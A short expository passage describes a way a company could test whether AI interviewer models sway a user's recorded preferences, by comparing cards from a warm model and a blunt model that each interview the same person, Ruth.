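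A company could check for the interviewer's influence by having two models, one warm and one blunt, interview Ruth a few weeks apart. If both cards record that she wants to know which answers are weak, she probably held that value before the interviews. If she appears to prefer warmth on the warm model's card and bluntness on the other, the cards reflect the interviewers more than they reflect Ruth.
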